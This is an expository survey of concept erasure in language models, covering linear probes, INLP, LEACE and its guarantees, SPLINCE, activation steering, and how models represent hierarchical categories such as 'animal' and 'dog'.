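# Can abstract and relational concepts be cleanly removed from a model?

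## What a concept is inside a language model, and what clean removal requires

Concept removal, also called concept erasure, means editing a neural network so that it can no longer represent or use a chosen concept. People try it to find out what a model depends on, or to remove a bias or dangerous knowledge. Many of the methods need only a set of labelled examples and follow the same procedure for every kind of concept, but the results may well depend on the kind. "Dog" is narrow and easy to picture, "animal" covers a million species, and "is the father of" describes a relation between two people rather than either person alone.

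Removing "animal" from a language model could mean several things, depending on what should happen to concepts like "dog". One could argue that "dog" has to go too, since a model that can still explain how dogs breathe, feed and breed has kept much of what "animal" means. Another goal is to keep "dog" and break only its link to "animal". A narrower goal is for the model to lose the ability to sort animals from everything else but still describe dogs and herring well. These goals are all coherent, and the same edit can meet one and fail another.

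### Activations, output vectors and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute something that it adds back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at any layer, called the activation, as the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. The vector for "bank" starts out much the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the layers then make the two vectors more different.

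At the top the model has to pick a next word. Every word in its vocabulary has a fixed vector of its own, the output vector (or unembedding vector). The model takes the inner product of the final activation with each output vector, and a function called softmax turns the products into probabilities:

P(next word y | text x) = softmax(activation(x) · output vector(y))

After "He is the", a final activation that points the same way as the output vector of "king" makes "king" likely.

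Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. Removal requires a more practical definition, in which a concept is a label that a person can attach to inputs or outputs, such as "is about an animal". Such a concept rarely has a dedicated neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so switching one off tends to disrupt other concepts while leaving part of the target concept in place.

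To find a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept's label from the model's activations. A linear probe for "animal" learns a list of weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive when the activation h comes from a sentence about an animal and negative otherwise. If the probe is clearly more accurate on new sentences than a constant guess, the concept is linearly readable at that layer. Larger, nonlinear probes can find more, but they may also compute the label from unrelated clues, so their successes are harder to interpret.

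A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. An attempt to erase "black" from that model would have targeted the wrong concept.

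### Concepts as directions

Most removal methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The standard example uses word vectors, where adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gives a result near "queen". *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies the same idea to output vectors, averaging differences such as "good" minus "bueno" and "bad" minus "malo" to get a direction for English versus Spanish. The formal version of the hypothesis in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) requires the difference to point the same way for every pair of items that differ only in the one concept, though its length may vary.

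*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear probe may separate two groups of activations with a flat boundary even though no single direction carries each member of one group to its counterpart in the other. Removing a concept by editing along one direction can therefore work for some pairs and fail for others.

It is still unclear how far the hypothesis holds. Its strong form covers all the features a network uses, and counterexamples have refuted it. Language models, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues argue that it is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be counted as a feature it doesn't cover. They want each claim to specify a model, layer, feature and dataset. An earlier result supports their caution. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored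 75% on analogy puzzles like the one relating king and queen, but below 30% on a larger and more varied set. Lee and colleagues also note that the main proofs of linear structure apply only to the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

### Three meanings of "abstract"

For parent and child concepts, researchers usually use WordNet, a database of English begun at Princeton University in 1985. It groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning, and joins the sets by "is a" links, such as "a dog is a mammal" and "a mammal is an animal". Children inherit their parents' properties. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, count 82,115 noun entries under the single root "entity", with the deepest 20 steps down. The hierarchy is not a perfect tree, since "letter" descends from both "document" and "text" and so falls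 under both physical things and abstractions. The first listed meaning of "tablespoon" is an amount, which puts it among the abstractions. An experiment that automatically takes its labels from WordNet will include these oddities.

One meaning of abstractness is height in such a hierarchy, which is best called generality. "Organism" is general because it covers bacteria, oaks and whales, yet people can see or touch many of its members. "Justice" is abstract in a different sense, because nobody can perceive it with the senses. Psychologists measure this second kind of abstractness by asking people to rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In the ratings that *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* uses, "banana" averages 5.0 and "glory" 1.45. According to *Specificity ratings for Italian data* (Bolognesi and Caselli, 2023), computer scientists usually use "abstraction" to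 mean generality, while cognitive scientists usually use it to mean distance from perception, so the two fields can misunderstand each other.

"Is the father of" is a relational concept, meaning that it needs two things in a fixed order. If Abraham is the father of Isaac, Isaac is not the father of Abraham. Neither scale captures this property. The concept isn't especially general, being narrower than "is a relative of", and the people it connects are concrete. A probe for the noun "father" could work on one person's activation at a time, but a probe for the relation has to account for both people and which of them is the father.

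Generality and low concreteness do overlap, though less than one might expect. Over 13,518 English nouns, Bolognesi and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.36 between a word's specificity in WordNet and its concreteness rating. Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024), in *Specificity ratings for English data*, replaced the WordNet measure with human judgement, showing people four words at a time and asking for the most specific and the most generic. On roughly a thousand words the correlation rose to 0.55, which still leaves all four corners occupied:

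| Word | Specificity (0 to 1) | Concreteness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| maggot | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| neurotic | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| body | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| knowledge | 0.00 | 0.13 |

So a finding that "abstract concepts are harder to remove" could mean at least two different things, and comparing "maggot" with "knowledge" cannot distinguish between them. Word frequency is another confound. Ravelli and colleagues found that generic words tend to be more common (a correlation of −0.475 between specificity and frequency), and common words appear in far more contexts in a model's training data.

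### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that later parts of the network use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or it may be correlated with something else that the model does use. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it.

The natural way to test for use is to take the information out and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model from Google. The basic step deletes from an activation h whatever lies along the probe's direction w:

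h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Deleting the direction w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). One deletion is rarely enough, so their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a new probe on what remains, deletes its direction too, and repeats until the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. They then let BERT predict words from the edited activations. The unedited model scored 94% in the main experiment because the word was visible in the input.

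A linear probe identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for a constant guess. Deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Probing was about as accurate for fine-grained part of speech (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on), at 90%, but deleting that information reduced word prediction accuracy to 12%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the deletion harmed the model's performance.

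Removing a concept at one place in the network tests only whether the model uses it there. The edit that gave the null result for phrase boundaries came just before the word-prediction step, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have done whatever they do with phrase structure. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that information goes unused, because a second copy or another pathway may replace the one that the edit destroyed.

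### Four tests of clean removal

It helps to split "clean" into four requirements, because edits regularly meet one and miss another.

Removal is complete if no probe can still recover the concept better than a constant guess. This depends on which probes are allowed, and the strongest guarantees cover linear ones. Removal has a behavioural effect if the model stops using the concept in what it writes. The phrase-boundary edit is complete, at least for linear probes, but has no behavioural effect.

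Specificity is how well an edit leaves everything else intact. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment that removed part of speech from BERT. The older method lowered word prediction to 15%, close to the original result. But it took 765 projections, in activations only 768 numbers long, and the same number of random projections lowered word prediction even further, to 5%. The method had removed part of speech as far as a linear probe could detect, but it had also destroyed nearly everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which aims to remove what linear probes can use while changing the activations as little as possible, needed only 45 directions. The probe's accuracy fell to 16%, near the 13% from constant guessing, while word prediction stayed at 71%. Removing 45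 random directions had almost no effect, so BERT does use part of speech, but the original result greatly exaggerated how much.

Changes to a model's weights can go wrong in the same way. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to lose knowledge about biological weapons and tested it with four-option questions. When they left out the part of the training that protects unrelated knowledge, the score on hazardous biology fell from 64% to 24%, about what guessing would earn. The score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 59% to 24%, so the model had lost practically everything that test could measure, which the biology score alone would not have shown. With the protective part restored, the model scored 30% on hazardous biology and 57% on general knowledge.

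With "animal" and "dog", specificity depends on how the goal is defined, because harm to "dog" could count either as collateral damage or as part of removing "animal". Preserving every child concept also conflicts with removing the parent completely. If "dog", "cat", "herring" and all the other children stay perfectly readable, even a linear probe can recover "animal" by adding up their scores. Removal must therefore either leave a remnant of "animal" or make some of its children less readable.

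Persistence means that the concept stays away when someone trains the model further. A model that has only learned not to express a concept may recover it after a little training, perhaps on a small sample of related text, whereas a model that has lost it should need about as much training as one that never had it. Attack prompts are a weaker check because they leave the weights unchanged, while further training alters them. Gandikota and colleagues searched for up to 5,000 optimisation steps without finding a prompt that restored their edited model's hazardous answers, which is good evidence that the model resists clever prompting but not that it would resist retraining.

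### Where to intervene

To remove a concept, one can edit activations while the model runs, change the weights, or change the training data. Edits to activations are exact, take little compute, and come with the best mathematical guarantees, but they leave the stored knowledge in place. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the edit, so this method barely counts as removal if removal has to last. That hardly matters to a scientist who wants to know which concepts a model uses.

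Unlearning usually means changing a model's weights. Gandikota and colleagues, for example, add small trainable matrices to the early layers and adjust them until the model's predictions on hazardous text resemble a novice's. The change is still there when the model is copied, but there is no formula for proving that the removal is complete, so the evidence has to come from testing.

The option that sounds most thorough is to filter the training data and retrain from scratch. This is very expensive for a large model, and how well it can work depends on the concept. A filter for one narrow topic is at least conceivable. A filter for "animal" would have to catch every text that mentions a living creature, along with most writing about cooking and much of medicine. It is hard even to say which sentences a filter for "is the father of" should remove, because a model can learn the relation from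 a page that lists a king and his sons without using the word "father".

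## Linear erasure and what it guarantees

For linear probes, a proof can settle whether a concept has been completely removed. Researchers found that proof about three years after the first general removal method. The early methods made concepts seem far harder to remove than they are.

The first attempts to remove gender from word vectors deleted hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", and left much of the information behind. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) learned the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is the repeated probing and deleting used in the original BERT experiments. On GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier could at first distinguish male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to 49.3%. Because the method needed so many rounds, Ravfogel and colleagues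 concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of separate directions.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) showed that INLP can delete more dimensions than necessary. It recast erasure as a game between a probe and an editor, in which the editor deletes a fixed number of dimensions, chosen to make even the best probe do as badly as possible. For linear regression, the exact solution is to delete the direction given by the covariance between the activations and the label. For classification, the paper found no formula, so its method, R-LACE, improves the probe and the editor in alternating small steps. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tried a simpler method, mean projection, which deletes the direction joining the average vectors of the two classes. One such deletion hid gender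 from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

### Equal averages leave a linear probe nothing to use

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, supplied the theorem that explains these results. Let X be the activation and Z the concept's label, with k possible values. X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor b + AX achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This has to hold for every convex loss function, a family that includes squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. They proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of two conditions that are easy to check on data:

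- Equal class means. The average activation is the same for every value of the label: E[X | Z = j] = E[X].
- Zero covariance. Cov(X, Z) = 0, writing Z as a list of k zeros and ones with a single one marking the class.

Hiding "animal" from every linear probe only requires making the average activation for sentences about animals equal to the average for all other sentences.

The proof that equal means are enough rests on Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is never smaller than the function of the average. Take any linear predictor and any convex loss L, and apply the inequality within each class:

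E[L(b + AX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + A·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + A·E[X], Z)]

The first step replaces each activation with the mean of its class, which cannot raise the loss. The second step uses the assumption that all the class means are equal, so the prediction becomes b + A·E[X] for every input. Every linear predictor therefore does no better than some constant prediction.

In the other direction, suppose the means differ. Start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, with all the probe's weights at zero. The slope of the loss in the weights for class j is proportional to the gap between the mean of class j and the overall mean. If there is a gap, a small change of the weights lowers the loss, and the probe has beaten the constant. The covariance condition follows from an identity for each coordinate i and class j:

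Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

Since every class has some probability, the left side is zero exactly when the means agree.

This gives a simple test for any edit of the form r(x) = Mx + c. The covariance between its output and the label Z is M·Cov(X, Z), so the edit achieves guardedness if and only if M sends every column of Cov(X, Z) to zero. Mean projection passes this test, though its inventors had not been able to prove it.

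### The smallest edit that works

Setting every activation to zero also passes the test. To keep as much as possible, Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit with the smallest mean squared change, and found a formula for it:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The first step is to centre the activation by subtracting the overall mean μ. The matrix W then whitens it, which means rescaling the space so that the data vary equally in all directions with no correlation between coordinates. P picks out the part that lies along the whitened covariance with the label, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. For a yes-or-no concept it reduces to

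r(x) = x − t(x)·d, with t(x) = (d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)

where d is the difference between the two class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Up to scale, t(x) is the output of the best least-squares probe for the concept. LEACE thus reads the concept off with the best probe available and subtracts a matching amount along the line between the class means.

A two-dimensional example shows why LEACE differs from plain deletion. Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the total covariance be [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, but the two coordinates are correlated. Whitening moves the point (3, 2) to about (1.94, 0.94), projection takes it to (0.37, 1.37), and unwhitening returns it to (1, 2). In general, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), whereas deleting the first coordinate would give (0, x₂).

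LEACE replaces the first coordinate, which held the concept, with x₂/2, its best linear prediction from the second coordinate. This adds no information, but it keeps the activation closer to those the later layers received in training. An orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero instead. INLP does worse. If it fits its probe by least squares, the first direction it deletes is (2, −1), which is not the direction in which the class means differ. Part of the difference survives, so a second round deletes the only remaining direction and reduces the whole activation to zero.

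| Method | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Mean squared change | Dimensions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | 1 |
| INLP, least-squares probe | (0, 0) | 4 | 2 |

LEACE can lengthen a centred activation, which an orthogonal projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at many layers, activations in some models grew until the outputs became NaN (not a number). They fixed this by blending in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the growth. The blend keeps the guarantee because any mixture of two matrices that send Cov(X, Z) to zero also sends it to zero.

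### The guarantee is equal for all concepts

The theorem applies however abstract the concept is. It needs a label on each activation, but the label can mean "dog", "animal" or "justice". Abstractness doesn't affect the maximum number of dimensions lost either. For a label with k values, the k columns of Cov(X, Z) add up to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are independent, and erasing the label removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing a yes-or-no label, such as "is about an animal" or "is about a dog", therefore removes at most one dimension from an activation that may have thousands.

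The number of directions INLP deletes, often in the hundreds, therefore depends mostly on the method itself. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech, which had 18 categories, from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common category.

Erasing some concepts can damage a model more than erasing others. In the LEACE experiments of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, erasing fine-grained part of speech (45 categories) lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 71%, while erasing coarse part of speech (12 categories, such as noun and verb) lowered it only to 90%. Erasing the more general label did less damage, but that label also has fewer values, so this comparison can't show that generality was the reason. They also erased each word's grammatical relation to another word,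 such as being the subject of a verb. This label has 41 values, nearly as many as fine-grained part of speech, but accuracy fell only to 87%, so relational labels are evidently not always the most damaging to erase.

A further check suggests that these losses came mostly from the missing concept. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the edited model the correct labels as an extra input. After LEACE, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. After INLP, it reached only 87% for grammatical relations and 92% for fine-grained part of speech, so INLP had also destroyed other information that the labels could not replace.

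### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop other layers from using it. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to the input of every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasers in order, applying each one and passing the edited activations on before fitting the next. This order is necessary because editing layer 1 changes the activations that reach layer 2, so an eraser fitted on the unedited model could miss part of the concept there.

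They again chose part of speech, which is highly abstract and also very general, since every word has one. A tagging program labelled about four million tokens for fitting the erasers and another four million for the test. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA and four of Pythia, a model family that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of study. As a control, they erased random subspaces of the same size. The scores below are in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The last column gives the score for guessing from token frequencies alone.

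| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

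Random erasure barely affected the models' predictions, while erasing part of speech made them much worse. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is difficult to interpret. Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than a baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only its grammar should still beat that baseline, because it could use the topic of a text to predict words, such as "ocean" in a text about whales. Some of the damage must have another cause, probably that later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training.

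As with BERT, a cruder erasure method exaggerates how much the model depends on part of speech. The score for LLaMA 7B rose to 3.24 with an orthogonal method, compared with 1.73 with LEACE. Part of speech is a general category that applies to every word, so erasing it is close to a worst case for damage. Belrose and colleagues wanted follow-up experiments on much narrower concepts that would test the model's behavior as well as how well it predicts text.

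### A success: source and language in document embeddings

Linear erasure works best when the model does little computation after the edit. A document embedding, for example, is a single vector for a whole text. People usually compare two embeddings with a dot product, so no later layers can rebuild what the edit removed. These vectors often reflect a text's source as much as its topic. If a political scientist groups senators' tweets and bill summaries by their embeddings, some groups will be mostly tweets and others mostly bill summaries, regardless of topic.

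In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase the source or the language of texts from the embeddings of ten models. After they erased the source, automatic groupings of newspaper articles and bill summaries matched human topic labels better for all ten models. For one small model, the share of texts in a group dominated by their own topic rose from 38% to 55%. Erasing language had a larger effect on a task that used the summary of a Swiss court case in one language to find the same case in another. For German and Italian, the best model ranked the right document first 18% of the time before erasure and 83% after.

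To check for harm, they also applied the erasers fitted on the political and legal texts to third-party benchmarks in two embedding models. The benchmarks covered legal search, news search and judging how similar two sentences are. Average performance did not drop in any of the three groups. This is a good test of specificity because the benchmarks were not used to fit the erasers.

Source and language are both rather abstract labels that apply across every topic, and both were removed cleanly. The conditions were favourable, however. The court publishes the same kinds of rulings in each language, so language carried little information about content, and erasing it removed little of that information. Language was also prominent in the embeddings. In the German and French summaries, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across datasets, Fan and colleagues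 found that erasure helped more when a single direction accounted for more of the variation (a correlation of 0.79).

Erasure did not help with a set of English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a handful of texts. LEACE uses the mean of each class, which is hard to estimate from a few examples. The same problem could make a rare, narrow concept harder to erase in practice than a broad one with plenty of examples, even though the theorem applies equally to both. Fan and colleagues also note that an earlier attempt to erase language for a different kind of search had mixed results.

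### Protecting a task that overlaps with the concept

Erasure does more damage when the concept is correlated with something worth keeping. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, even though gender and profession are related. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) reports a much larger drop on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. The task is to name the type of bird, and the concept to erase is the background. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background fell from 57% to 14% after LEACE.

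*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called SPLINCE. Guardedness determines which directions an edit must delete, but not where the edited activations end up. LEACE chooses where they end up so as to keep the total change small, while SPLINCE does so to keep the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label unchanged.

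In the two-dimensional example, suppose the task label has covariance (1, 1) with the activations. LEACE changes this to (1/2, 1), which removes part of the task signal. SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which also erases the concept but keeps the covariance at (1, 1). Its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. No such edit exists if the task's covariance points in the same direction as the concept's, because the edit would have to both delete and preserve that direction. This is a real risk when the concept and the task label are closely related, as with "animal" and "dog".

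SPLINCE and LEACE both scored 14% on Waterbirds, probably because they delete the same directions and a new classifier trained on the edited activations can adapt to any other difference between the edits. Making an edit small or aiming it carefully helps a network that stays fixed afterwards, as a language model does, or a classifier whose training penalises large weights.

Pont and Garth got a better result by first training a transformation of the activations that makes the task and the concept depend on separate information, and then applying LEACE. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose to 74%, well above the unedited model's. The erased concept was the background in both cases, and LEACE hid it from linear probes to a similar degree with or without the transformation. The damage came from how the original activations tied birds to backgrounds, not from how abstract either concept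 is.

### Steering as a special case of LEACE

Many people who try to remove a concept from a generative model use activation steering instead of LEACE. Steering changes the activations along a chosen direction while the model generates text or images. The usual method for removal takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, scales it to a vector s of length 1, and removes the component along s from each activation h. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that this is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and vary equally in all directions without correlations.

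Activations in real models rarely meet those conditions. The recipe still makes the class means equal, so it keeps the guarantee against linear probes, but it changes the activations more than necessary. In the table above, the recipe is the orthogonal projection, which makes a change of 2 when 1.5 would be enough.

People often vary the steering strength β in h′ = h − β(h · s)s, but only β = 1 erases the concept's component. At β = 0.5 the component is halved, and a new probe can double its weight to compensate. At β = 2 the component changes sign, which tends to replace the concept with its opposite and leaves it as readable as before. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes the same point about a wider family of filters that shrink directions without deleting them. These filters are invertible, so a newly trained linear probe can compensate for them. A model whose output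 changes after strong steering may therefore still fully represent the concept.

Gaintseva and colleagues mainly wanted to swap one concept for another, and their formula, MidSteer, gives the smallest edit that does so. After the edit, the activations covary with the old concept as they previously did with the new one. When there is no new concept, MidSteer reduces to LEACE. They used it to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL. An automatic score for how well a picture matches the word "horse" fell from 71.0 to 51.2, about what ordinary pictures of motorcycles get. Requests for motorcycles still produced motorcycles, whereas ordinary steering at β = 2 also damaged those images.

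They tried the same formula on less concrete concepts. In SDXL, swapping violence for peace cut the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0. In the chat model Llama 2 7B, swapping toxicity for helpfulness had little effect on four unrelated concepts, but it cut the toxicity score only by about a quarter, from 0.371 to 0.281, which is far short of removal. The scores come from different instruments, and these two swaps used a much higher steering strength, so the results can't show whether abstract concepts are harder to swap than concrete ones.

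### What the theorem leaves open

Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. Suppose the activations of one class are +1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time, while those of the other class are −1 and +9 in the same proportions. Both means are zero, so the label is linearly guarded, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns only a constant guess. Yet the rule "positive means the first class" is right 90% of the time. Skewed distributions like these may help explain why the probe for part of speech in BERT stayed slightly above a constant guess after LEACE, though small differences between the training and test data would have the same effect.

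The theorem also covers only the data distribution on which the eraser was fitted. The class means may differ again on new text, or even within part of the original data. *Null It Out* points out that gender can be guarded across a set of biographies and still be readable among the nurses alone. The biography experiment in *LEACE* shows a possible consequence. The classifier's success at recognising people's professions differed between women and men by an average of 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after it. Retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised the gap to 0.158, although no linear probe could read gender from the set as a whole. Similarly, an eraser for "animal" fitted on encyclopedia articles might do little on recipes or fables.

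The theorem does not cover nonlinear probes. After INLP had reduced linear probes for gender to chance accuracy, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may turn the remaining gender information back into a form that linear probes can use.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a concept became readable again after erasure. The concept was how extended an object appears in the sky. A linear probe explained 90% of the variation in it before erasure with LEACE and essentially none afterward, even on new data. One attention step later, a linear probe could read it almost as well as if it had never been erased. The experiment doesn't show whether the network rebuilt the same representation or formed a different one from other information.

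## How language models lay out categories and subcategories

The guarantee for linear erasure applies equally to "animal" and "dog", but it doesn't cover how erasing one affects the other. That depends on the angle between the directions that represent them in the model. If the directions were perpendicular, an edit could delete either concept and leave the other intact, but if they nearly coincided, deleting either would remove most of both.

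Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, described precisely how categories are laid out in the output vectors, which a model compares with its final activation to choose the next word. In their account, the vector for "dog" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes dogs from other animals. Critics replied that much of the evidence would look the same for meaningless categories, and a later theory explains the rest by simple word statistics. The account covers only the last step of the computation, though *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also found hierarchies in middle layers, in a separate subspace for each domain.

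### What a concept vector has to do

Park and colleagues start from what should happen when someone adds a concept's vector to the final activation. Adding the vector for "animal" must make an animal word more likely to come next. It must not affect concepts that can vary freely alongside "animal", such as whether the text is in English or French. It must also leave distinctions within the category alone, so if "dog" was three times as likely as "cat" before the edit, it must still be three times as likely afterwards. For a concept W with vector v, an activation h and any α > 0, this means

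P(W = 1 | h + αv) > P(W = 1 | h)

P(Z | h + αv) = P(Z | h)

for every concept Z that is either separable from W or subordinate to it. The contrast between dogs and cats is subordinate to "animal" because all the words on both sides of it are animal words. An earlier definition from the same group covered only separable concepts. It would have accepted a vector that raised "animal" mainly by raising "dog", which really represents a mixture of the two.

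The stricter requirement constrains the inner product of v with every word's output vector. If g(y) is the output vector of word y, then under softmax the log odds between two words are h · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), so adding v changes them by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). That change must be zero for "dog" and "cat", so both words have the same inner product with v. The same holds for any two animal words, and for any two words that aren't about animals. Animal words must also have a higher inner product with v than other words, or adding v would not raise their odds relative to other words.

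An ideal "animal" vector therefore gives every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", the same value and all other words a single lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues expect the values from trained models to scatter narrowly around these two levels rather than match them exactly. The gap between the levels also gives each vector a natural length, which makes it meaningful to subtract "mammal" from "bird" and treat the result as the contrast between them.

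### Why whitening comes in

A model's predictions don't determine the angles between its output vectors, including whether two of them are perpendicular. The predictions depend only on the dot products between activations and output vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every output vector and halving the first coordinate of every activation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it turns the perpendicular output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular.

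Park and colleagues settle the matter by whitening the output vectors γ(y):

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

The whitening transformation here comes from the output vectors of the entire vocabulary, while LEACE computes its whitening transformation from activations. The group argued in an earlier paper that using the output vectors makes the directions for separable concepts, such as male versus female and French versus English, perpendicular to each other.

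### The theorem

In the whitened space, ideal concept vectors must satisfy several equations, of which these two matter most for removal:

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(mammal)) = 0

Adding v(mammal) − v(animal) to an activation shows why the first equation holds. Words outside the animal category have a product of zero with both vectors, so their odds relative to one another don't change, but mammals become more likely relative to other animals. The difference therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals, which is subordinate to "animal". By definition, adding v(animal) must not affect that contrast. In the whitened space, a vector that doesn't affect a contrast is perpendicular to the contrast's vector, so their product is zero. Writing the first equation for birds and for mammals and subtracting one from the other gives the second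 equation.

The same reasoning makes successive steps down the hierarchy perpendicular, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the step from "mammal" to "dog". It also makes the contrast between plants and animals perpendicular to the contrast between birds and mammals.

A small example satisfies both equations. Let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). "Mammal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the "animal" component. Deleting the first coordinate removes "animal" completely but leaves (1, 0) for "mammal" and (0, 1) for "bird", which are still distinct. If real models matched this picture, an edit could remove a parent concept and keep its children distinguishable.

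Park and colleagues also describe a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a polytope, a shape with one corner for each alternative. Three alternatives form a triangle, and by the theorem, this triangle is perpendicular to the parent category's vector.

### The test on WordNet

The main test used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. For every WordNet category, Park and colleagues collected the words at or below it, so "dog" counted towards both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and dropped any category with fewer than 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories.

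The researchers estimated each vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups. An ideal vector gives all members of a category the same value, so they chose a direction along which the category's words have a high average and little spread. If μ is the average whitened vector of the words and C is their covariance, this direction is u = C⁺μ, scaled to length 1, and the category's vector is v = (u · μ)u. Most categories have too few words to estimate a covariance in 2,048 dimensions reliably, so the researchers used a standard correction that pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler form.

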